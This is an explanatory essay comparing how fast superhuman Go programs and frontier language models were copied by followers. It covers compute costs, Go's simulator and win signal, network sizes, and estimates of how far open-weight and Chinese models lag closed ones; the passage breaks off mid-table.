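Prime Intellect, an AI company, gave Jang about $10,000 worth of computing. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he spent about $4,000 on exploratory research and $3,000 on the final run, and kept some of the rest to put the program online. The exploration cost more than the final run, so estimates like Huang's, which leave it out, omit much of what a replication costs.

Jang reports that his best model won 77% of 104 games against the latest stable release of KataGo. If that were a fair measure of strength, an individual would have overtaken the strongest open Go program for less than $10,000.

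But Jang trained his program to beat KataGo. The AutoGo site, where people can play against it, describes the program as "trained from self-play". In the interview, however, Jang explained that he had trained the online version with best-response training, a method that rewards the program whenever it beats a fixed opponent. His opponents were KataGo networks, which other people had trained using many GPU-years of computation. When he spoke in May 2026, he was still checking whether he could train a program from scratch. The 77% result cannot come from that attempt, because he tested the model on 6 April and the from-scratch experiment in his code is dated 26 April.

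Training a program to beat one particular opponent is also much easier than training it to play Go well. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes a program that learned to beat KataGo, when KataGo played without search, after 20.4 GPU-days of training. That was 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo's network. A more capable attacker, which beat KataGo even when KataGo used search, needed 14%. Another attacker beat a version of KataGo with a modified passing rule, but would lose to the ordinary version. A program can therefore have a high win rate against KataGo and still have serious weaknesses.

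So Jang has shown that a strong program is cheap to train when an even stronger one is available to train against. He has not shown that a few thousand dollars is now enough to learn from scratch what AlphaGo Zero did. In his view, being first always takes far more computing than catching up, partly because later teams can use existing systems to get started, and partly because the first team cares more about making the program work than about making it cheap.

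Jang had hoped to find out whether faster GPUs had made KataGo's methods unnecessary. He says that a program that starts by training against KataGo needs none of them, and that the choice of network design no longer matters much. He also found that varying the search effort made little difference, whereas Wu had measured a 1.37-fold saving. Jang calls these impressions preliminary, and starting from KataGo may hide the benefit of methods that matter most when a program learns from scratch. By the time of the interview, he had not succeeded in building a strong program mainly by scaling up, without KataGo's methods.

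One of Jang's own shortcuts does apply to training from scratch. He found that a network could learn to evaluate the end of a game on a 9 by 9 board, where games are short, and then apply what it learned to the full board. AlphaGo Zero, which trained from scratch, took roughly 30 hours to catch up with a program trained on human games.

Training from scratch on a small budget is possible but slow. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, describe a program that learned Go from the rules alone in five months, using what they call modest computing resources and no search during training.

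## Which features of Go made it easy to copy?

Go's rules fit in a short program, every finished game has a clear winner, and a network small enough to run on a gaming graphics card can play at a superhuman level. These features explain how volunteers, and a programmer with fewer than 30 GPUs, could build the kind of system that DeepMind had not released. A frontier language model is harder to copy because training it takes a huge amount of text and a large stock of practice tasks, many of which no program can grade, and the finished model needs a rack of expensive processors just to run.

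### A simulator in ten rules

John Tromp and Bill Taylor state the whole game in ten short rules on the web page *The game of Go*. The rules cover turns and captures, forbid any move that would recreate an earlier position, and end the game after two passes in a row. Taylor writes that they are precisely what a computer needs to know, and the page links to a version written as a program.

That program is a perfect simulator. Given any position and move, it produces exactly the position that follows. Silver and colleagues explain that AlphaZero's tree search relied on the rules to work out where a sequence of moves would lead, to detect the end of a game, and to score it.

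A follower with a simulator can generate its own training data. AlphaZero began with random moves and played 21 million games of Go against itself. A developer can also create the kinds of positions the training lacks. Wu started 5% of KataGo's practice games from unusual openings, and gave Black free extra moves in 5%. Jang told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he had taken random positions from old games and run new searches on them, without playing any new games. By contrast, a company training a model to negotiate cannot return to a real meeting and try a lower offer.

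Self-play also provides an opponent of exactly the right strength. Two copies of a beginner win about half their games each, so even a network that plays at random gets useful results from the start. Patel explained in the same Dwarkesh Podcast episode why the success rate matters so much. If a learner succeeds with probability p, one attempt yields on average

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

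bits of information. At even odds that is one bit. At a success rate of one in 100,000 it is about 0.00018 bits, so the learner needs some 5,500 attempts to find out as much as one evenly matched game would reveal.

An untrained language model would learn very slowly by trial and error. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it would need roughly 100,000 random guesses to complete "The sky is" with "blue", and useful tasks require long runs of correct tokens. A written example gives the right token straight away, so developers start with text and leave trial and error for later.

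Large language models need a great deal of text. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and took 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP to train, so it would have used about 300 billion tokens, or three million books at 100,000 tokens each.

Still, the need for text is a smaller obstacle than it sounds, because people have already written it and much of it is on the public web. A follower only has to collect and clean it. A Go developer doesn't need outside data but has to generate games by having the program play itself. According to *ELF OpenGo*, Facebook used 2,000 GPUs to play the games and 8 to train the network on them, so more than 99% of its GPUs were making data. For the basic stage of training, data may be easier to get for a language-model developer than for a Go developer.

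The difficulty comes later, when the model has to practise tasks. Developers then need environments, which are programs that set a task, carry out the model's actions and check the result. An environment for fixing a software bug needs a copy of the project, the software it depends on, and tests that show whether the bug is gone. Someone has to build each environment, and it covers one bug or one family of bugs, whereas Tromp and Taylor's ten rules cover every position that can arise in Go. For many tasks, such as choosing a patient's treatment, nobody knows how to build a faithful environment, because no program can determine how a real patient would have responded to a different treatment.

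Recent work on chess suggests that the saving comes from having exact rules, not from anything particular to Go. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a chess program from random weights on one machine with eight GPUs, using 3.25 million games of self-play over two and a half days. Searching 100,000 positions per move, the program scored 53% over 100 games against Stockfish 13, a strong conventional chess program, which was limited to 200,000. Braun tested it only against this handicapped opponent, so the result doesn't show how it would do against people or against Stockfish at full strength. Still, one person got this far with one machine, though he was following others in chess and used some of KataGo's ideas from Go.

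### Every game has a winner

Two people usually end a game of Go by agreeing which surrounded groups can't be saved, then counting those groups as dead and adding up the score. A program can't rely on agreement, and Tromp and Taylor's rules don't require it. Under these rules, a player's score is the number of their stones on the board plus the number of empty points that connect only to their colour. White also gets a bonus for moving second, usually 7.5 points, and the half point prevents a tie.

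Jang told the Dwarkesh Podcast that this can look odd to a human player. Stones that anyone would consider lost still earn points until the opponent captures them, so programs have to keep playing long after people would have stopped. But any computer can score any finished game immediately, and every computer will get the same answer.

That answer trains the network. For each position, AlphaZero's training reduces the quantity

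l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a)

together with a small penalty on large weights. Here z is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost, and v is the network's forecast of z. If the network forecast 0.2 and the player lost, the first term is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44, and training pushes the forecast down for that position and others like it. A single game is a noisy guide, since a player can throw away a winning position with a later blunder. Over millions of games the blunders average out. For an almost empty board, Jang says, the forecast settles near even odds, as it should.

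The other term trains the choice of moves. In it, p(a) is the network's probability for move *a*, and π(a) is the share of the search's visits that went to that move. Suppose that the network considers three moves and the search makes 800 visits:

| Move | Network's probability | Search visits | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 80 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.30 | 640 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.20 | 80 | 0.10 |

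The network gave A the highest probability, but the search looked further ahead and found that B was better. The second term is about 1.19 and would fall to its minimum of about 0.64 if the network's probabilities matched the targets. Training therefore moves probability from A and C to B.

The network gets a move target from each searched position whether or not the player went on to win, so even a lost game provides many useful corrections. KataGo's 2019 run produced 241 million searched positions from 4.2 million games, or about 57 move targets for every win or loss, even though Wu recorded only about a quarter of the turns.

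The search is only as good as the forecasts it uses, so the results of finished games still matter. Jang told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the search isn't guaranteed to improve on the network's own choice of move. If the network misjudges late positions, the errors travel back up the tree, and the search can recommend a worse move than the network would have picked alone. Training can correct these errors because late positions are easy to learn. The board is nearly full, and few moves remain before the final score. Once the network judges those positions correctly, searches from slightly earlier positions become reliable, and the network gradually learns to judge positions further back towards the opening.

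Facebook's training run shows the risk of replacing a game's true result with an estimate. To save time, its program resigned games that its network rated as lost. *ELF OpenGo* reports that early in training the network overrated White's chances, so Black resigned too soon. This lowered the network's forecasting error, presumably because its wrong forecasts caused the results they predicted. Wu avoided the problem by making KataGo play every game to the end, with less search once one side was clearly losing.

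Without search, a program learns little from knowing only who won a game. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Jang gave the example of two equally strong programs that play 100 games of 300 moves each. One wins 51 because it happened to play one better move in a single game. Training on the winner's moves in those 51 games would mean copying about 7,650 moves, only one of which is an improvement. Reinforcement learning on language models usually relies on the final result alone, and attempts to add something like Go's tree search have not yet replaced that approach.

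A program can reliably check a language model's results on some tasks. It can compare the answer to a sum with the correct number, check a proof written in a formal language line by line, or run code against tests. These checks are close to Go's, and they made it possible to train reasoning models. They are a little less reliable, though, because a model can reach the right number by bad reasoning, and tests catch only the mistakes that somebody thought to test for.

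Much of what people want from a language model has no such check. No program can compute whether an essay is good, whether legal advice is sound, or whether a research question is worth a year's work. In his introduction to the interview with Jang, Patel writes that language models can already run experiments and tune settings pretty well, but struggle to choose the next question or get out of a dead end. That one project's experience fits the idea that models improve fastest where a program can mark their work, but doesn't prove it.

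Developers can pay people to rate answers, or train a second model to predict those ratings and use its predictions as scores. But raters disagree with each other, and the second model's scores are estimates used in place of a result, like Facebook's resignations. Training can end up rewarding answers that the second model scores too highly.

Another problem with long projects is that the result comes late. AlphaZero spent about 0.2 seconds on each move in training, so a game of 211 moves gave it a result after about 42 seconds. In Patel's example of a long task, an agent has to work for two days before anyone can tell whether it succeeded, which is about 4,000 times as long.

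### Megabytes and terabytes

The network in AlphaZero, in Facebook's program and in the final version of Wu's 2019 program has 20 blocks, each with two convolutions, and 256 channels. A channel is one number for every point on the board, and a convolution computes new channels from the old ones. To get one new number at a point, it takes a weighted sum of all 256 old channels at that point and its eight neighbours. It reuses the same weights everywhere on the board. The count runs as follows:

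1. One convolution has 3 × 3 × 256 × 256 = 589,824 weights.
2. Two convolutions in each of 20 blocks make 40 × 589,824 = 23.6 million.
3. The layers that read the board and produce the outputs add a little, for a total of about 24 million parameters.

A smaller network is enough to beat people. Wu gave the rough label "superhuman" to his earlier network with 15 blocks and 192 channels, which has about 10 million parameters by the same calculation. Later networks did not grow much either. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that the strongest KataGo networks at the end of 2023 had 18 blocks and 384 channels. Ordinary blocks of that size would hold about 48 million parameters, but these networks used a modified design that needs fewer.

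The leading open-weight language models of 2026 have about a trillion parameters or more. Inkling, which the American company Thinking Machines released in July, has 975 billion. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a day later, has 2.8 trillion, about 120,000 times as many as the Go network.

| | Go network, 20 blocks | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 24 million | 2.8 trillion |
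| Memory at two bytes per parameter | about 48 megabytes | 5,600 gigabytes |
| Hardware to hold it | any recent graphics card | 70 processors with 80 gigabytes each |

Storing each parameter in half a byte loses some accuracy but shrinks Kimi K3 to 1,400 gigabytes, which fits on 18 such processors, or on five newer chips that hold 288 gigabytes each. A university department or a small company could afford such a machine, but it isn't a home computer. Facebook tested its Go program on a V100, a data-centre GPU, but *ELF OpenGo* says an RTX 2060, a gaming card, should perform comparably.

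The difference in arithmetic is much smaller than the difference in memory. A Go network applies each weight at all 361 points of the board, with one multiplication and one addition each time, so evaluating a position takes about 17 billion FLOP and a move that uses 1,600 playouts takes about 27 trillion. A language model uses each weight roughly once per token, so Kimi K3 would need 5.6 trillion FLOP per token if it used all its weights. One superhuman Go move would then take as much arithmetic as about five tokens of text. The actual number of tokens is probably higher, because models of this size generally use only some of their weights for each token. All the weights still have to be in memory, because any of them could be used for the next token.

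In Wu's tests, Facebook's program ran 16,000 playouts in 9 seconds on one V100. At that speed a 1,600-playout move takes 0.9 seconds and costs less than a tenth of a cent at a rental price of $3 an hour. A whole game costs about eight cents. A private copy of a large language model that runs on seventy processors is expensive even when it is barely used. At the same rental price, the processors cost $210 an hour whether they answer one question or thousands.

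A hosting company can spread the cost of the hardware among its customers, so most people can use an open-weight model without owning the hardware. They then depend on the host, whereas people can run KataGo on a home computer without relying on anyone else.

A Go program also works well on slow hardware. In *ELF OpenGo*, doubling the playouts made even the final model about 200 Elo points stronger, so someone with a graphics card half as fast can accept a somewhat weaker opponent or wait twice as long for each move. A language model that doesn't fit in the card's memory must keep loading its weights from slower memory or storage, which can make it too slow to be worth using.

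Go networks can be this small partly because search makes up for what they lack. Braun's chess network, which has 6.32 million parameters, scored 1,658 on his rating scale without search, 2,456 with 100 searches a move, and 3,251 with 100,000. Silver and colleagues note that Go's rules also suit neural networks. They are the same at every point on the board, as a convolution assumes, and they don't change when the board is rotated or reflected, so AlphaGo Zero could turn each training position into eight. Neither property is essential, because AlphaZero didn't multiply its training positions this way and the same method worked for chess, where pawns move only forwards. A language model, by contrast, has to store facts about people, places, languages and programming tools as well as whatever skill it has, and a small network doesn't have room for them all.

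### What a company can buy instead

These features explain why a person with modest means could copy superhuman Go. A rich company may not need the same help. Tencent built Fine Art with the help of its databases of human games, and a company can likewise pay to collect text, hire engineers to build environments, employ raters and rent a data centre. The features didn't make the first copies cheap, either, since Facebook had all of them and still used 2,000 GPUs.

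These features may not be much help in predicting the lag between companies, because they helped DeepMind as much as its followers. The leader in language models has no perfect simulator or win signal either, and it has to pay for the same enormous network. If a missing feature slows the leader and the follower equally, capabilities will arrive later and cost more, but the follower won't necessarily fall further behind.

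A leader could stay ahead longer if it built up something that followers can't easily reproduce. DeepMind couldn't do this in Go, because anyone with the rules and enough computing power could generate training games as good as its own. A language-model developer's environments, ratings and records of how people use its products are harder to reproduce because they take time and staff to build up, and the company can keep them private. A follower without them has to build its own, find a public substitute, or learn from the leader's outputs.

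## How far behind the frontier have open-weight and Chinese language models been?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, estimates that in early 2026 the best open-weight language models were about four months behind the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private and sell access. Free Go programs took 26 months to reach the level AlphaGo showed in Seoul. Comparing the two numbers directly exaggerates the difference, because they measure different things. The closest equivalent to the Go figure is the time a downloadable model took to match a particular landmark closed model. That took 14 to 16 months for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and five to nine months for later landmarks.

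### Turning many tests into one score

Researchers can tell which of two Go programs is stronger by having them play each other, but they usually compare language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. No single benchmark can measure a lag over several years. A good 2026 model and a much better one both score near 100% on a test that was hard in 2023, and every 2023 model would have scored close to zero on a test hard enough for 2026.

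The solution comes from school exams, where examiners have to compare pupils who sat different papers. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. It assumes that the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

A model succeeds half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty, 73% of the time when its ability is one unit higher, and 88% of the time when it is two units higher. CAISI records which models solved which tasks and finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit this record. The models don't all have to take the same tests, as long as the tests overlap enough to compare the models.

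CAISI then scales the scores so that every 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. In May 2026 it scored OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, at 800. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so if DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

A single ability score hides differences between fields, and the estimated lag depends on how much weight each field gets. CAISI gives equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. A group that cared mostly about software could get a different lag from the same answers by weighting the fields differently.

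Epoch AI has its own composite measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the American company Anthropic released in June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI.

### One lag, step by step

Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. The scores below come from the table Epoch AI published with its May 2026 estimate.

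| Model | Developer | Weights | Release date | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | closed | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | closed | 18 November 2025 | 153.45 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | closed | 5 March 2026 | 157.73 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | open | 20 April 2026 | 151.60 |

The calculation runs as follows:

1. The first closed model to score at least 151.60 was Gemini 3 Pro.
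2. From 18 November 2025 to 20 April 2026 is 153 days, so the lag was 5.0 months.
3. The best closed model on 20 April was GPT-5.4 Pro, so the gap was 157.73 − 151.60 = 6.1 points.

Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.35. The gap jumped to 7.8 points, while the lag grew by three days.

The 5.0-month figure depends on how the lag is measured. Closed developers release a new best model only every few weeks or months, so nobody can say on which day the frontier passed 151.60. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* describes three ways to estimate the lag: count from a leader just above the follower, count from one just below, or draw a smooth line through the leaders' scores. Counting from Gemini 3 Pro, the leader just above Kimi K2.6, gives the 5.0 months. Counting from GPT-5, the leader just below, gives 8.4 months. A straight line between the scores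 of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro reaches 151.60 in late September 2025, which gives 6.8 months.

Near-ties make the lag even harder to measure. GLM-5.1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, came out on 7 April 2026 and scored 149.94, only 0.06 points below GPT-5. Under a strict rule, it had not matched GPT-5, which was exactly eight months old, so its lag was eight months. If near-ties count as matches, the next clear record was Gemini 3 Pro's, so its lag was 4.6 months. The margin of error on GLM-5.1's score runs from 147.55 to 157.07, so a difference of 0.06 is meaningless. Some tolerance for ties is therefore reasonable, but the amount of tolerance can change the measured lag by months.

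### Epoch's estimates from 2024 to 2026

Epoch published its first estimate in 2024, before it had the ECI. TIME quoted the lead researcher, Ben Cottier, as saying that the best open model was on a par with closed models "but with a lag of about one year". The main example was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, which matched the first version of GPT-4 about 16 months after GPT-4 came out.

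In October 2025 Epoch AI repeated the exercise with the ECI, using models released since January 2023. For each score on the index, it measured how long open models took to reach it after closed models had. The average lag was 3.5 months (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3), which Epoch rounded to three. The average gap in scores was 7 points. Epoch counted an open model as having caught up if the difference in scores was not statistically significant, so DeepSeek-V2, with 125 points, counted as matching GPT-4, with 126, after about 14 months.

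Much of the drop from about a year to about three months comes from the change of method. The October estimate also covers 2023 and 2024, the period that the earlier one described. The two estimates also differ on Llama 3.1 405B. It came out 16 months after GPT-4, but on the ECI it was level with the best closed model of its day, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was one month old. This was possible because closed models had improved only a little between GPT-4 and the summer of 2024. Llama 3.1 stayed level with the frontier until September, when OpenAI released o1-mini, one of its first reasoning models.

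The May 2026 estimate covers only 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To judge significance, it resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated the index each time. An open model counted as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations. The lag averaged four months and the gap averaged 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11).

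This rule is generous, since an older closed model can come out ahead 94 times in 100 and still count as matched. When Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the lag rose to six months. The 8-point gap suggests a similar lag, since the frontier takes almost seven months to rise that much at 14 points a year. Anyone who quotes the four-month figure should probably quote the six-month one too.

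Epoch describes the May lag as slightly larger than the October one. The difference doesn't show that open models were falling behind, because May's four months lies well inside October's interval and the two averages are calculated differently. October's average gives each level of the index equal weight. May's gives each day equal weight, and the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. For example, Kimi K2.6 was 5.0 months behind Gemini 3 Pro when Kimi was released and 6.3 months behind by 28 May.

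The true lag could be longer than Epoch's estimate, because closed developers don't always release their best models and open developers may tune theirs more heavily to public tests. But missing scores can make the lag look longer than it was. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro came out on 24 April, inside the window, but has no ECI score in Epoch's table.

Epoch AI has not published a newer estimate of how far open-weight models lag in general ability. The later entries in its *Open-weight models* each cover a single field. They put the lag at about seven months on a test of assembling IKEA furniture (September 2026) and six to seven months on hacking tasks (October 2026).

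Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, produced a newer general estimate in September 2026. It used data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla put the lag at about 4.4 months. Mozilla also calculated that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 for closed ones. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief has described the report as partly advocacy, but the 4.4-month estimate is close to Epoch's, which comes from a different kind of measurement.

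### Chinese developers

Open-weight models and Chinese models are overlapping but different groups, though people often treat them as the same when they discuss these lags. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, but Alibaba offers its largest Qwen models only as an online service. The American companies Meta, Google, OpenAI and Thinking Machines have released open-weight models, including Meta's Llama 3.1, the strongest open model of mid-2024.

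A separate Epoch AI analysis, with data up to December 2025, found that every frontier model since 2023 had come from the United States and that Chinese models trailed by 4 to 14 months, with an average of seven. For each day, Epoch measured how long it had been since the best US model scored no higher than that day's best Chinese model, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag was longest at GPT-4's level, which no Chinese model passed until May 2024. By the end of the data, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, though Alibaba's Qwen3-Max was only about 1.5 points short.

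The Chinese lag of seven months is twice the 3.5 months that Epoch found for open-weight models over nearly the same period. Part of the difference is real, because Llama 3.1 is open-weight but not Chinese. But the Chinese figure is an average over days with a one-point tolerance, and the open-weight figure is an average over index levels with a statistical test, so we can't tell from these figures how much closer open-weight models were.

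By 2026 the distinction between open-weight and Chinese models had almost disappeared in practice, because Chinese companies made the best open-weight models. On the day Moonshot released its open-weight Kimi K2.6, Alibaba released a preview of its closed Qwen 3.6 Max, which scored 1.4 points lower. CAISI compares countries, so its 2026 results also describe the open-weight frontier. In May it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the US frontier. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December, a lag of six months.

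Chinese labs can also release a model before its weights. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights on 27 July. The evaluator Arena ranked Kimi K3 above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and Kimi K3 beat the newest American models at one kind of coding. The headline is based on these rankings, which compare models on a given day and don't measure how many months one is behind another.

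Stanford's 2026 AI Index can be misread in the same way. Caixin Global (2026) reports that the index found a 2.7% performance gap between the top American and Chinese models, which doesn't show how far apart they were in time.

### Matching a chosen leader

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) asked how long open models took to match one important closed model completely. They divided the history of language models into three eras, each beginning with a closed model that introduced a new kind of ability, and chose four benchmarks for each era. They set the best result in an era to 100, scaled the other models' results to it, and averaged the four benchmark scores.

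| Era | Chosen leader | Open model that matched it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | just under 20 months from ChatGPT's launch |
| Reasoning | o1-preview, September 2024 | updated DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 | 8.5 months |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 months |
| Agents | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months |

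The first time in the table is calculated from the release dates, and the other three are from SemiAnalysis. DeepSeek released the original R1 about four months after o1-preview, but R1 scored 12.1 points lower, so the lag is measured to the May update instead.

Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era, but three eras are very few for a trend, and the result depends on which models they chose as leaders. They start the agent era with Claude Opus 4.5 because experts found it more reliable to use, although GPT-5.2 outscored it on their tests. Measured from GPT-5.2, the agent era's catch-up time is only 29% shorter than the reasoning era's. Opus 4.5 also never led the ECI, because Gemini 3 Pro had come out six days earlier with a higher score.

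The early era is even more sensitive to which model is chosen as the leader. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, scored 95.5. About 7.5 months later, in December, DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1, which Cloutier and colleagues accept as a match. If GPT-4o were the chosen leader, the first era's catch-up time would be shorter than the second's, and the halving would disappear. There is a good reason to use the first model of each era, because others have to reverse-engineer the model that introduces a new kind of ability. But the evidence for faster catch-up is better described as a fall from well over a year to about half a year.

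### Why the estimates disagree

Some of the largest disagreements between estimates come from using different tests, which is easiest to see by comparing estimates for the same follower. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, another composite of benchmarks, and compares each open model with the earliest closed model that had the same score.

| Open-weight model | Tests | Closed model at the same level | Lag |
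|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's own selection | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | about 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Artificial Analysis index | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, including non-public tests | GPT-5 | about 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Cloutier and colleagues' agent tests | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
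| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |

The choice of tests alone changes DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag from two months to eight. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, so it could not have picked the ones on which the model did badly. *How far behind are open models?* found a similar split across 17 benchmarks, with open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones.

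The estimates also cover different spans of time. The lag rises and falls as models come out, so an estimate from a short span can reflect a high or low point. On the Artificial Analysis index, the lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, and DeepSeek released its next model, R1, a month later.

The 2026 estimates of general ability put the best open-weight models about two to ten months behind the frontier. Four to eight months is a sensible central range. The lower end applies to public tests and lenient rules about ties, and the upper end to private tests or a strict requirement to match.

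### Which comparison with Go is like for like?

The 26 months for Go is the time it took to reach one fixed level, which people chose because AlphaGo's win was a famous jump. Epoch's four-month average covers every level the frontier passed through, including small improvements, and it counts many models that fell just short of a level as having matched it.

The equivalent for language models is therefore the time taken to match a landmark model. GPT-4 is probably the best choice because it was well ahead of all other models at its release. SemiAnalysis chooses its leaders on a similar basis.

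| What followers had achieved | Go | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Another firm reached the leader's level | about 12 months (Tencent) | GPT-4: just under 12 months (Anthropic), 14 months (first Chinese model) |
| Anyone could download a system at that level | AlphaGo: 26 months; AlphaGo Zero: about 16 | GPT-4: 14 to 16 months; o1-preview: 8.5; Claude Opus 4.5: 4.8; GPT-5.2: 6 |
| Such a system ran on one consumer graphics card | 26 months | a year or less |

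The figure for Anthropic is based on Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024. It scored 126.8 on the October 2025 version of the index that Epoch AI used, and GPT-4 scored 126. Another firm may have matched GPT-4 slightly earlier, so the figure is an upper limit on how long rivals took. Rivals caught up with GPT-4 about as fast as Tencent caught up with AlphaGo, if the online results of Tencent's program, Fine Art, count. The public's wait for a downloadable equivalent was about a year shorter for GPT-4 than for AlphaGo.

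However, a downloaded language model is much harder to run than a downloaded Go program. Tom's Hardware reports that the best open model that fits on one GPU scored 23 points below the top open model on Mozilla's chart. A stricter comparison with the Go lag would therefore measure how long it takes a model that fits on a home graphics card to match a former leader. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that this takes a year or less, which is still less than half the Go lag.

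As with Go, counting from a public release leaves out the time when only the leader had the system. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. Counting from then, an open model first matched it after about 21 months instead of 14. For AlphaGo Zero, counting from the day *Nature* received DeepMind's manuscript gives a lag of 22 months instead of 16. Including these six or seven months makes little difference to the comparison between Go and language models, but it matters more for estimating how long a leader has a capability to itself.

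## Why did language models spread quickly although they cost far more to train?

GPT-4 took thousands or tens of thousands of times as much computation to train as KataGo. Even so, the public waited only 14 to 16 months for a downloadable model as good as GPT-4, compared with 26 months for a Go program as good as AlphaGo. A high cost delays only those who can't pay it, and several companies could pay to match GPT-4 because they expected to earn far more than they spent. The cost also fell every year as training methods improved. The public got these models because a few of the companies chose to release them for free.

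### How much more computation?

Counting FLOP makes it possible to compare training runs on different chips. NVIDIA's *Tesla V100 Data Sheet* (2018) puts the top speed of the V100, the GPU on which KataGo trained, at 15.7 trillion FLOP per second in single precision, a format that uses four bytes for each number. For KataGo's 2019 run, that gives:

1. 27 GPUs × 19 days = 513 GPU-days, or about 44 million GPU-seconds.
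2. 44 million seconds × 15.7 trillion FLOP per second = about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

The same method gives about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP for Facebook's ELF OpenGo. The language-model figures below come from Epoch AI, which grades its confidence in each entry. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains that developers often don't report training computation directly, so its researchers have to estimate it.

| Training run | FLOP | Confidence | Multiple of KataGo |
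|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2019 | 7 × 10²⁰ | calculated above | 1 |
| ELF OpenGo, February 2019 | 3.7 × 10²² | same method | about 50 |
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | confident | about 5,700 |
| Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | likely | about 8,300 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | likely | about 30,000 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | speculative | about 95,000 |
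| Grok 4, July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | speculative | about 720,000 |

The multiples are rough, partly because KataGo's training compute is uncertain. No program keeps a chip at its top speed for 19 days, so KataGo may have used less than 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. But the V100 can run at up to 125 trillion FLOP per second with less precise numbers, which Go programs seem to have used. Facebook's program ran 16,000 playouts in 9 seconds on one V100, or about 30 trillion FLOP per second, twice the chip's maximum in single precision. If KataGo worked the same way, it could have used up to about 5.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, which would lower the multiple for GPT-4 to about 3,800. The multiple for Grok 4 is even less certain, because the entry for xAI's training run is speculative.

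Using a Go figure from the same database does not solve the problem either. Epoch AI lists 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP for AlphaZero, less than the figure for KataGo, although AlphaZero used 5,064 chips. Over AlphaZero's 41 TPU-years, that would average about 85 billion FLOP per second per chip, or about half a percent of a V100's top speed. Epoch AI's figure for AlphaZero probably leaves out most of the self-play games.

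The size of the gap depends on which Go program is used for comparison. With Facebook's run as the baseline instead of KataGo's, GPT-4 took about 570 times as much to train, and the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 took about 110 times as much.

### What the $6 million leaves out

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the cost of training V3 at about $6 million, based on the GPU hours used and an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek then used V3 as the base for R1, and in January 2025 many people took the company's success as proof that a frontier model costs only about $6 million. The GPUs were H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 for Chinese customers that calculates as fast but exchanges data with other chips more slowly.

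| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
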